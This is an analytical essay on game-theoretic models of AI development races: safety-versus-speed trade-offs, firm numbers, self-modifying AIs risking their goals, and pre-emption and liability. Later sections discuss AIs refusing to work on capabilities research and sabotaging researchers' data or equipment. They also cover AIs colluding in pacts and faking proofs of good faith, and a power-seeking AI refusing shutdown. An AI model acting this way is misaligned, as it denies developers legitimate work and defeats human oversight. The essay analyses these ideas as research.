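In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so a high *μ* means capability matters much more than risk-taking. The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 3 and *e* is 1.

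| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here for two reasons. A team that cuts safety bears the extra risk only if it wins, and in a crowded race it rarely expects to win. When capabilities are public, the size of the lead also matters, and the average gap between the top two teams shrinks from 1 with two teams to 0.5 with five.

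However, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster if each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At *μ* = 10, going from two such teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

Information raises the danger in the table because rivals can see when they are close. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 2.9 and 2.8. If these are secret, both teams know that they are strong and take full precautions. If they are public, the leader must cut its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. Information can also reduce the danger. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, a leader that can't see its rival's capability chooses safety of 0.6, but one that can see how far ahead it is takes no risk.

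Which effect is larger depends on how often rivals are close in capability and how much they mind losing. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private. In this model, the risk is still lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own.

### When luck helps decide the race

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Research is rarely that predictable. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. Their parameter *m*, called *decisiveness*, measures how strongly performance affects the result. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at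 *m* = 6 and 98% at *m* = 20. As *m* rises and luck disappears, the leader's safety approaches *L*/*e*, as in the original model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to be worthwhile. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In an example with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when *m* is below 6.

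Public knowledge is harmful when rivals are level, and luck matters most in those races. For two level states, cutting safety by 0.01 raises the chance of winning by about 5 percentage points when luck plays a small part (*m* = 20), but by only 1 point when it plays a larger part (*m* = 4). Level rivals therefore become much more careful as luck grows. Secret races are dangerous mainly because states that know they are weak take risks, and a little luck changes their behaviour less.

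The switch at 6 is specific to that example and may not matter much even there. If luck plays no part, the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas is just under 50%, whether capabilities are public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and rushed to build its own, but by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, had the opposite effect. It showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried its own satellite programme. These cases illustrate the theory but are weak evidence for it, because they mostly show countries speeding up and give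 little information about how much safety they gave up.

The advice for AI depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive in the early stages of research and more decisive once developers know what works. Announcing that two companies are level could be harmful if more computing power now reliably produces more capable models, but it could help if breakthroughs still depend heavily on luck.

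This warning is about knowing a rival's capability, whereas players in a Stag Hunt need to know whether the rival is holding back. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace was information about capability, while its review of Anthropic's risk report was about how carefully the company was behaving. An inspector could in principle publish what it learns about a company's behavior and keep its capability confidential, though this leaves open how soon the inspector would detect cheating.

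Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, both states become less careful, because each controls only part of the risk. In Conitzer's games, by contrast, restraint was easier when a second project added danger of its own. The results differ because the second project in Conitzer's games increased the total danger, while Emery-Xu and colleagues divide a fixed total weight between the two states' safety, which weakens each state's reason to be careful.

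A larger lead may not always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a 2021 model by Stafford and others, a wider gap reduced the risk when enmity was low but increased it when enmity was high.

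### When more competitors make things worse

In the models above, a team's resources are fixed, and adding a team leaves the others as strong as before. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead let firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of being the first to build AGI, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

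The main result is that splitting the same industry into more firms makes AGI development both faster and more dangerous. The total resources stay the same, but each firm devotes a larger share of its own to speed.

They also find that a firm that builds AGI can expect to gain only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. For instance, suppose a safe win is worth 10, a catastrophe costs every firm 40, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. The winner can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. But a firm that lets a rival win can expect −12, so it races, although it would prefer that nobody built AGI. Dziuda gives this explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, and the same reasoning applies in Conitzer's second game.

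Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. Below it, extra resources make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with two or three developers and improve it in one with many.

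In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models each lab as having its own computing power, so a new lab adds to the industry's total. Every lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. Gan fits the model to an assumed scenario, not a forecast, in which three racing labs spend half their computing power on research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

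| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 81% |
| Three, with one pace set for all | 0.06% | 6% |

Each lab ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others, and it also gains by taking the prize from them. More labs make both problems worse. In the three-lab race, a lab delays another month only if doing so reduces the danger by 33 times as much as would justify the delay if all the labs moved at a common pace.

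These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, the competitive pressure on each lab peaks at three labs and then falls. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

Polborn (2025) reaches a different conclusion. In its model, danger appears only when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be equilibria. The case against going from one developer to two is therefore stronger than the case against going from four to five. All of these results are theoretical, since researchers can't observe the same AI industry with different numbers of firms.

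The models also differ on what one cautious firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a firm credibly commits to moving more carefully. In Gan's calculation, rivals slow down only partly. If one of three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all, the others cut research from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

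### Does safety really cost speed?

All these results depend on safety slowing developers down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the most obvious reason to think it does: a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki evidently sees a trade-off too. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

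But some safety work makes a product better. Customers want an AI that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts, and a company that hands its research to AI needs results it can trust.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues can be extended so that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by *a* instead of 1. The follower must then give up *L*/*a* of safety to overtake, and the leader can maintain safety of *L*/(*ae*). With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, halving *a* from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety to 0.4, and at *a* = 0.2 the leader can be completely safe. If safety raises the score, both teams choose as much of it as they can, so the dilemma disappears.

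More realistically, some precautions help a developer enough to make up for the delay they cause, and others don't. Suppose safety up to 0.6 doesn't slow a team down, and safety beyond that slows it by the full amount. No team has a reason to go below 0.6, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can go up to 0.8 without falling behind. Even at *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is then 20% instead of 80%. Competition now threatens only the precautions beyond those useful to the developer, so it matters a great deal which precautions those are.

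Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market in which one company provides a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The firms pay for the model's mistakes, such as giving a customer bad legal advice, and can reduce them with further safety training. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because fewer mistakes lower a firm's costs and help it take business from its rivals. The provider may still invest too little in safety, because the fees it negotiates don't fully reward it for the benefits.

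Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful, and expressly leaves out catastrophic risks. The exclusion matters because buyers can punish only the failures they notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace. A chatbot that misleads customers every week loses sales, but a precaution against a loss of control that has never happened attracts no extra customers and would mostly protect people who never bought the product. The assumption that safety slows developers down is therefore doubtful for everyday reliability, but fairly sound for precautions against rare disasters.

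### When the same AI does both kinds of research

Automated research complicates the trade-off because an AI that can improve models can also study how to make them safe. Even if the AI becomes twice as good at both tasks, the company still has to decide which task gets the next hour of computing time, and competition from rivals still pushes the company towards capability.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers replace their systems twice as quickly, they have only half as long to use each generation for safety research. Competition makes this worse by drawing both people and AI away from safety work.

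Better safety research still helps, but labs respond to it by racing faster. In Gan's model, making it 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old pace. But because speed is now less dangerous, they raise capabilities research from 50% to 61% of their compute, and the risk rises back to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the benefit.

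Requiring more safety work has similar limits. If every lab spends 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing labs still face a 54% chance of catastrophe, compared with 4% if they all move at the same pace. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed.

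Gan's results depend on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with time. Half of the labs' normal safety learning needs no compute of its own, and even a lab that paused its capability research would keep learning. If safety knowledge came only as a by-product of building more capable systems, a slower lab would reach each level of capability knowing no more about safety than a faster one. It would also spend longer running dangerous systems, so even labs that could agree on a common pace would have no safety reason to slow down.

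Real safety research probably contains some of each. Researchers can't study how a very capable model misbehaves until someone has built it. But once it exists, they need time to test it, understand the results and fix the problems. A developer can skip those steps to stay ahead, even if the same AI did all the research.

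## AI systems that risk their own goals to keep up

A developer that skips safety work to stay ahead may lose control of the AI it builds. An AI that is free to modify itself or build a successor is still hypothetical, but it could face the same choice, and skipping safety work could put its own goals at risk.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to reduce suffering, discussed the problem in a blog post, *Self-improvement races*. The post compares self-modification to a charity's choice of a new director. A director who has succeeded elsewhere may make the charity more influential, but may also turn it into something its founders would dislike.

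CLR argues that changes that will probably make an AI more capable are easier for it to find than changes it can prove safe, so it can improve faster if it accepts unproved ones. But each of these might alter its goals. When several AIs compete, each has a reason to take risks that it would refuse if it had no rivals. CLR concludes that this "can lead to unintended outcomes with near certainty".

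### Two AIs and one risky modification

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are competing for a resource. Each values winning with its original goals at 1 and losing at 0. It also values winning after its goals have changed at 0, because it would then use the resource for something else. If neither AI modifies itself, each has a 1/2 chance of winning. A certain modification raises that chance to 3/4 if only one AI uses it, but each still has a 1/2 chance if both do. The modification changes the goals of an AI that uses it with probability *q*.

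| | B modifies | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A modifies** | (1 − *q*)/2, (1 − *q*)/2 | 3(1 − *q*)/4, 1/4 |
| **A refrains** | 1/4, 3(1 − *q*)/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |

If B refrains, A does better to modify when 3(1 − *q*)/4 is more than 1/2, that is, when *q* is below 1/3. If B modifies, A does better to modify when (1 − *q*)/2 is more than 1/4, that is, when *q* is below 1/2. But at any *q* above 0, both do better if neither modifies than if both do.

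The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma for *q* below 1/3. At *q* = 0.2, an AI that modifies alone gets 0.6 and leaves its rival with 0.25, so both modify and get 0.4 each instead of the 0.5 they would get if both refrained. Between 1/3 and 1/2, the game is a Stag Hunt. At *q* = 0.4, each AI should refrain if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to refrain. Above 1/2, an AI does better to refrain whatever its rival does.

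These numbers support CLR's claim that rivals can push each other into changes neither would make alone. They don't support "near certainty", because both AIs modify only if the risk is below one half. But the risk can build up over many modifications. Suppose each AI can make up to ten, each of which triples its odds of winning (as going from 1/2 to 3/4 does) and has a separate 20% chance of changing its goals. Each AI does best to make one more modification than its rival, so both make all ten. The winner then has an 11% chance of still having its original goals, and each AI's chance of winning with its goals intact falls from 50% to about 5%.

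The example treats every change of goals as a total loss. If the changed AI would still achieve half of what the original wanted, AIs would accept risks twice as large.

### Can an AI keep to changes it can prove safe?

CLR's first premise is hard to dispute. Any change that an AI can prove safe and useful will also probably work, so dropping the demand for proof can only give it more changes to choose from. The field's history suggests that it gives many more. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes an AI that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a working system that drops this requirement, which the company considers impractical, and keeps changes that improve its test results. The system's developers gave up proof to make progress, without any race between AIs.

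CLR cites two theorems to explain why proof is difficult. The first, *Rice's theorem*, is about properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. Pursuing a particular goal is one of these properties.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a gate, a program that approves or rejects proposed updates. Suppose a gate is meant to approve every real improvement and nothing else. Someone could write an update that first runs the gate on the update's own code, then behaves badly if approved and well if rejected, so that either verdict is wrong.

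A gate can still reject every bad update, most simply by rejecting all updates, but it can't also approve every good one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers can build AI with a guaranteed property from parts they have already verified, using only operations that preserve the property. Developers would first have to define the desired behaviour precisely, which is difficult. Checking a finished system is also often impractical, even when it is possible in principle. For example, a network with a 300-bit input has 2^300 possible inputs, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

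CLR accepts that an AI could limit itself to changes it can prove correct. Rice's theorem implies that such an AI would miss some real improvements, but it doesn't show how many or how valuable they would be. The theorem therefore supports the claim that caution slows an AI's progress, but not that the slowdown is large enough to decide a race.

The second theorem, *Löb's theorem*, matters for an AI that acts only on formal proofs. If the AI could prove the statement "if I can prove this plan safe, then it is safe", which looks like reasonable confidence in its own logic, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the plan safe, however dangerous the plan was. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can prove that its proof of a statement would be reliable only if it can already prove the statement.

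An AI faces the same problem when it tries to approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms, because it would have to trust the successor's proofs in general. It can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

There are ways around the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions in which each agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a more basic reply, that AI's recent success came from statistical learning, not logic. An AI that judges its successors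 by evidence never needs the kind of proof that Löb's theorem rules out, so the theorem gives us little reason to expect such an AI's goals to change.

CLR also mentions Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*, that the only way to find out what most complex systems will do is to run them. CLR calls this idea "more fuzzy" than the theorems, but the idea describes today's large neural networks quite well, since their developers learn how a new model behaves mostly by testing it.

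An AI could also choose a standard of evidence between proof and guesswork. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets the user limit the chance of ever accepting an update that is not an improvement. With a limit of 5%, the system might allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first update, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Later updates then need stronger evidence, which takes longer to collect, and a rival with a looser limit can move faster.

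This guarantee covers only the performance the tests measure. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates, each of which raises the test score but lowers the true score. An AI could therefore follow its testing rules and still drift away from its goals.

### Do modifications really change goals?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, explains how an AI may learn a goal that only coincided with success during training, a failure known as *goal misgeneralisation*. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for using keys to open chests in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

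An AI that trains a successor could also fail to pass on its goals. Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded for making paper clips and has come to value bending metal. If it trains a successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting. The first AI can easily copy the reward, but its learned goals are spread across billions of parameters that it may not be able to interpret.

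Experiments show that self-training can weaken the behaviour that developers want. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tracked models that set and solved their own coding tasks, and found that their safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps. They also tested a coding agent that wrote down lessons from its past work. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any lessons, but only 54.4% after three rounds of collecting them, although its underlying model hadn't changed.

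On the other hand, *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) found considerable stability. In 54 runs, six commercial models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. All six kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity, even in a run that continued for 101 versions. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The models also couldn't change their own parameters, and Salib expects the danger to come from that kind of change.

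The two results are compatible, because an AI can keep describing its values in the same words while behaving differently. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) found that coding agents assigned different values differed in performance, but that this gap shrank to about a third of its size when the agents could edit their values. This suggests that the edits affected the agents' behaviour, though not that the agents gave up anything they were trying to protect.

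None of these systems had strong goals it was trying to preserve. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that some observations researchers cite don't by themselves establish drift across updates. There is good evidence that careless self-improvement can weaken trained restraints, but hardly any on what happens when a capable AI checks how each change would affect its goals, so the value of *q* for such an AI is unknown.

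### Faster hardware and more copies

An AI could upgrade itself without changing how it thinks, by running on faster chips, starting more copies of itself or using specialised tools. Salib argues that even these upgrades carry some risk. Many of an AI's learned goals may refer to itself, such as maximising the metal that *it* bends, and an exact copy with that goal would compete with the original. Large groups of copies may also behave in ways that no member intended, as governments and companies do. And an AI that runs thousands of times faster might face such different opportunities and trade-offs that its priorities change.

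Readers of a shorter version of the paper were unconvinced. One suggested that an AI could delete its copies once they had finished their tasks and forbid them to copy themselves. Salib agreed that some upgrades are less risky, but thought they were also less likely to transform an AI's capabilities. When a reader proposed keeping backups, Salib answered that an AI whose goals had changed would not want to restore the old ones.

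The readers' argument about hardware is the stronger one. A moderately faster chip that runs the same program gives the same answers sooner, and Salib concedes that such a chip is unlikely to alter an AI's goals. Copies are riskier if their goals refer to themselves, but an AI can limit the danger if it controls the machines they run on.

Safe upgrades don't end the race. If both AIs can buy faster chips, the contest remains even, and a risky modification that raises one side's chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4 is as tempting as before. Safe upgrades help only if one AI gets so far ahead that it no longer needs the risky modification, or if they make the AI better at checking its changes. In a discussion of *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, one commenter expects most AIs to prefer gradual, low-level changes, but thinks that early AIs in an arms race will be short of time and choose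 riskier ones.

### Would AIs race harder than people?

CLR expects AI systems to risk their own goals to keep up, because their goals could differ much more than those of human groups. Two countries may dislike each other and still agree that either one's victory would be better than a takeover by an uncontrolled AI. An AI with human values that faces an AI with very strange ones has less to lose by risking its own goals.

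Suppose, in the example, that each AI considers its rival's victory half as good as its own, provided the rival's goals haven't changed. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma only if *q* is below 1/6, instead of 1/3. Refraining is the better choice whatever the rival does once *q* exceeds 1/3, instead of 1/2. (In terms of the enmity *e* that Armstrong and colleagues used for rival teams, the limits are *e*/3 and *e*/(1 + *e*).) At *q* = 0.2, two AIs that would otherwise both modify could both refrain.

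The goals of competing AIs may not differ so much. The six models in Stroganov's study came from four companies and stated many of the same values. If future rivals also come from a few companies with similar methods, they may have more in common than two hostile governments. But similar goals don't guarantee a peaceful contest. Two AIs that each want to bend all the world's metal themselves have the same kind of goal, but they are complete rivals.

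CLR acknowledges, however, that AIs may be better at communicating and negotiating compromises. At *q* = 0.2, an agreement not to modify would raise each AI's payoff from 0.4 to 0.5. One participant in the discussion of *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that sufficiently rational AIs would never miss such an opportunity, and would build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals. Another replies that an AI clever enough to prove its good faith could also fake the proof. If AIs could make binding agreements, perhaps by reading each other's code, wide differences in their goals would matter much less.

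### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Salib goes further than CLR's counterpoint, arguing that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. If people should fear a more capable AI because its goals may conflict with theirs, then a less capable AI should fear it for the same reason. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes the same argument more briefly. Salib adds that words such as "fear" can be read as metaphors, because the argument only requires that AIs act as if they had such attitudes.

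Whether an AI would in fact hold back depends on when it acquires three capabilities:

- improving itself;
- recognising that an improved version might have other goals;
- *aligning* an improved version, which means making its goals match the AI's own.

An AI that improves itself risks creating a successor that doesn't share its goals. If it learns to align its successors before it notices this danger, it never has a reason to pause. If it can improve itself before it notices the danger, it does so for a while and then stops. If it notices the danger first, it doesn't start improving itself until it has solved alignment.

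Salib considers the last case the most likely, in which AI becomes able to improve itself before alignment is solved. Recognising the danger seems easiest, as most people can follow the argument and GPT-4 could already explain it. Improving AI also requires expert knowledge. Alignment looks hardest, because there are probably many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with exactly the intended goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

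So far people, not AI systems, decide whether to build the next model, so the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic doesn't refute the prediction. It does show that the prediction depends heavily on AI systems making that decision. Manheim acknowledges in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that a developer can also retrain an AI that refuses to help. Manheim addresses the essay partly to future AI systems and warns them that they would be working on their own replacements.

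A more serious difficulty is that an AI could solve alignment for itself without being aligned with people. It would then have no reason to hold back, and could build ever more capable successors that all shared its unwelcome goals. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related point that an AI may well want to change itself, but not in ways people would like.

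Salib sees this danger and calls the pause a chance for people to solve alignment first. Salib reasons that if an AI could solve alignment before it could even improve itself, people would probably have solved it already. But one commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* observes that the problem might be slightly too hard for people and within reach of a slightly more capable machine. Another notes that an AI would have advantages people lack, including access to its own program and to the process that created it. Upgrades that preserve its values might then be fairly easy to find. In that case *q* would be small and AIs would modify themselves freely, which would be safe for their goals but not necessarily for people.

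Even if AIs did fear self-improvement, competition might force it on them. Salib thinks they could jointly refrain, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to show one another their plans. Salib also suggests the game may be a Stag Hunt. In the example, that is true only for a limited range of risks, and at lower risks each AI would break an unenforced agreement.

A pact would also have to include every serious competitor. An AI that didn't care whether its goals survived would always modify itself, and for any *q* below 1/2 its rivals would do better to do the same. Commenters on Manheim's essay expect AIs to reason much as people do, telling themselves that another company's AI will go ahead anyway. One commenter recalls a role-playing exercise in which the AIs, all with goals their makers hadn't intended, refused to improve themselves for fear of what they would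 create. This is weak evidence, because it was a game set up by people who already knew the argument.

A successful pact might not be good for people either. Salib suggests that AIs might also corrupt human researchers' data, plant bugs or damage their equipment to stop them from building more capable systems. AIs that could do this would already have escaped human control.

### Gans's model of an AI that declines power

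Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a formal model to reach a conclusion like Salib's. (Gans and Gan, who modelled competing AI labs, are different people.) In the model, a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. An AI whose goal is to make paper clips starts without that strength. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that to gain power it must switch on an AI whose goal is to accumulate power.

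The paper-clip AI never switches on an AI that seeks power, because the new AI would soon be stronger and would use all available resources to become stronger still, leaving none for paper clips. It does switch on research AIs, because they have no power to take its resources. It therefore remains too weak to seize anything from people and has to trade with them.

Gans considers whether the paper-clip AI could instead instruct the power-seeking AI it creates to hand over the resources and stop. The power-seeking AI could never be sure it had gathered enough, so it might refuse to switch itself off. Gans also admits that the result fails if an AI can grow more powerful as a single system and keep its original goals. Salib considers the model's assumptions highly debatable for much the same reason.

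The model also leaves out rivals. Without a rival, the paper-clip AI keeps its resources by refusing. If a rival might build a power-seeking AI, the paper-clip AI could lose everything by refusing. Suppose that in the earlier example an AI that modifies alone is certain to win. An AI that expects its rival to modify then gets 0 by refraining, so it does better to modify at any *q* below 1. If both modify at *q* = 0.9, each gets 0.05 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both refrained.

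Restraint is also an equilibrium at that level of risk. An AI that modifies gets 0.1 if its rival refrains and 0.05 if its rival modifies too, so refraining is the better choice if the rival has at least an 11% chance of refraining. At *q* = 0.6, that chance must be at least 67%, and below *q* = 0.5, modifying is better even if the rival is certain to refrain. Gans's conclusion can therefore hold under competition if the modification is very likely to change the AI's goals, but not if the AI has a better than even chance of keeping them.

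## What moving first is worth

A player that would rather hold back may still race for fear that its rival will get there first. How strong that fear should be depends on what being first is worth. People use "first-mover advantage" for three different things. A player can be first to reach a prize, such as an AI that lets its owner dominate a market or a battlefield. It can attack before its rival does. Or it can commit to a course of action first, so that the rival has to adapt. The prize alone can make companies and states hurry, even if nobody threatens or promises anything.

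### How pre-emption works

Pre-emption means acting earlier than one would like, only because a rival might act first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Each firm has a reason to wait because the technology gets cheaper every year, but the first to adopt it earns extra until the other does too.

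A simpler example has the same logic. Two companies can each deploy a powerful AI. The first to deploy, at date *t*, gets a payoff of *t*, up to a maximum of 10. The payoff rises with *t* because a later system is more capable and better tested. The other company gets 2. If both choose the same date, a coin toss decides which counts as first.

A company without a rival would wait until date 10. If two rivals, A and B, both plan to do so, each can expect (10 + 2)/2 = 6. But A can get 9.9 by deploying at date 9.9. B can foresee this and deploy at 9.8, and so on. The undercutting continues as long as leading is worth more than following, so it stops at date 2. One company deploys then, and both get 2. Competition has removed the whole advantage of being first and left each company with 4 less than it could expect if both waited until date 10.

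If the follower gets 6 instead of 2, the undercutting stops at date 6 and both companies get 6. The follower's payoff therefore determines how long the companies wait. The first mover's maximum payoff matters little. With a follower payoff of 2, the companies would still deploy at date 2 even if the value kept rising until it reached 100 at date 100.

A lead changes this. If B cannot deploy before date 7, A can safely wait until just before then and collect almost 7.

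To check whether the undercutting depends on ever smaller steps in time, Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, let firms act only on fixed dates. That game has a single symmetric equilibrium, which approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's result as the dates move closer together.

The same analysis covers rivals who discover the race late. Suppose the companies don't realise they are competing until date 5, and deploying simultaneously would leave both with nothing. Each then deploys at once with a probability of (5 − 2)/(5 − 0), or 60%, and tries again a moment later if neither has moved. They deploy simultaneously about 43% of the time, and each can again expect only 2. This time they lose the prize by deploying simultaneously instead of by deploying early.

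Fudenberg and Tirole found that firms can also wait in equilibrium if the gain from pre-emption is small enough. In Steg's account, adopting late together must be worth at least as much to each firm as any earlier lead. If the two companies could deploy jointly at date 15 and get 12 each, neither would gain by deploying earlier for 10 or less. But each would have to trust the other to wait, because the rush to date 2 would still be an equilibrium.

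### A catastrophe that drops out of the comparison

Early deployment in this example only reduces the prize. Tan adds the possibility that the AI escapes control and harms both players. The players are two states, and one of them will deploy first. The AI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It works as intended with probability *π* (the Greek letter, not the number 3.14), and otherwise causes damage *D* to each state. If it works, the follower receives a share *S* of its value. The expected payoffs are:

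- leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Both lines contain the expected damage (1 − *π*)*D*, so it disappears when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*),

however large *D* is.

Suppose deployment costs 10 and the follower gets no benefit from the AI. The AI has an 80% chance of working, and if it fails it causes a catastrophe that does 200 in damage to each state, so the expected damage is 40 each. Leading is better than following if a working AI is worth more than 10/0.8 = 12.5. But if the alternative were that nobody deployed, a state would deploy only if a working AI were worth more than (10 + 40)/0.8 = 62.5. If it is worth 50, the leader can expect 40 − 40 − 10 = −10 and the follower −40, so each state would rather lead, even though both would get 0 if nobody deployed.

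Tan calls the range between these two thresholds, here 12.5 to 62.5, the "suicide region". If the catastrophe becomes twice as bad, the lower threshold stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 112.5. The greater danger therefore doesn't delay deployment, but it widens the range in which a state deploys an AI even though it wishes nobody would deploy one.

A *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who cares equally about both states, would wait even longer than a single cautious state, because the planner counts the damage to both. If a catastrophe does 200 in damage to each state, the planner's threshold is (10 + 80)/0.8 = 112.5. A cautious state that considered only its own risk and waited until 62.5 would still deploy too early for the two states together.

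The danger can even speed up deployment if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state gives its own AI an 80% chance of working and its rival's only 70%. It then expects to lose 60 if it lets the rival go first, but only 50, including the cost of deployment, if it deploys its own AI, even if that AI is worth nothing to it. Tan calls the difference in expected damage the "saviour premium", and suggests that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all reasoned this way in public. A serious accident might not slow such players down, because fear of a larger catastrophe raises the premium.

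### Making the leader pay or share

Tan proposes two ways to restore the planner's threshold. The first is a liability that only the leader bears, so that it no longer cancels out. It must be 2*D*, or 400 in the example, because the planner counts the damage twice. A court might not survive a real catastrophe, so the developer would have to deposit the money beforehand, for instance in escrow.

Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and considers the scheme more practical for severe but survivable disasters. But the deposit may not need to be that large, because in the formula, the developer loses it only if the AI fails. Under the proposed scheme, a developer would forfeit the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 80 is enough in the example, because that is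 the two states' combined expected damage. A developer might still accept that loss if the prize were large enough.

The second remedy is to share the prize, for example through a *windfall clause*, which is a promise to distribute part of any enormous gains from AI. With the same numbers, the follower's share must be fairly close to one half for sharing to work.

| Follower's share | AI value at which leading beats following |
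|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 |
| 40% | 62.5 |
| 44.4% | 112.5 |
| 50% | never |

The required share rises towards 50% as the catastrophe gets worse. At exactly 50%, each state would prefer the other to deploy first and bear the burden of doing so. The table also shows that Tan's argument doesn't depend on the winner taking everything, because a follower who receives a fifth of the value has little more reason to wait than one who receives nothing.

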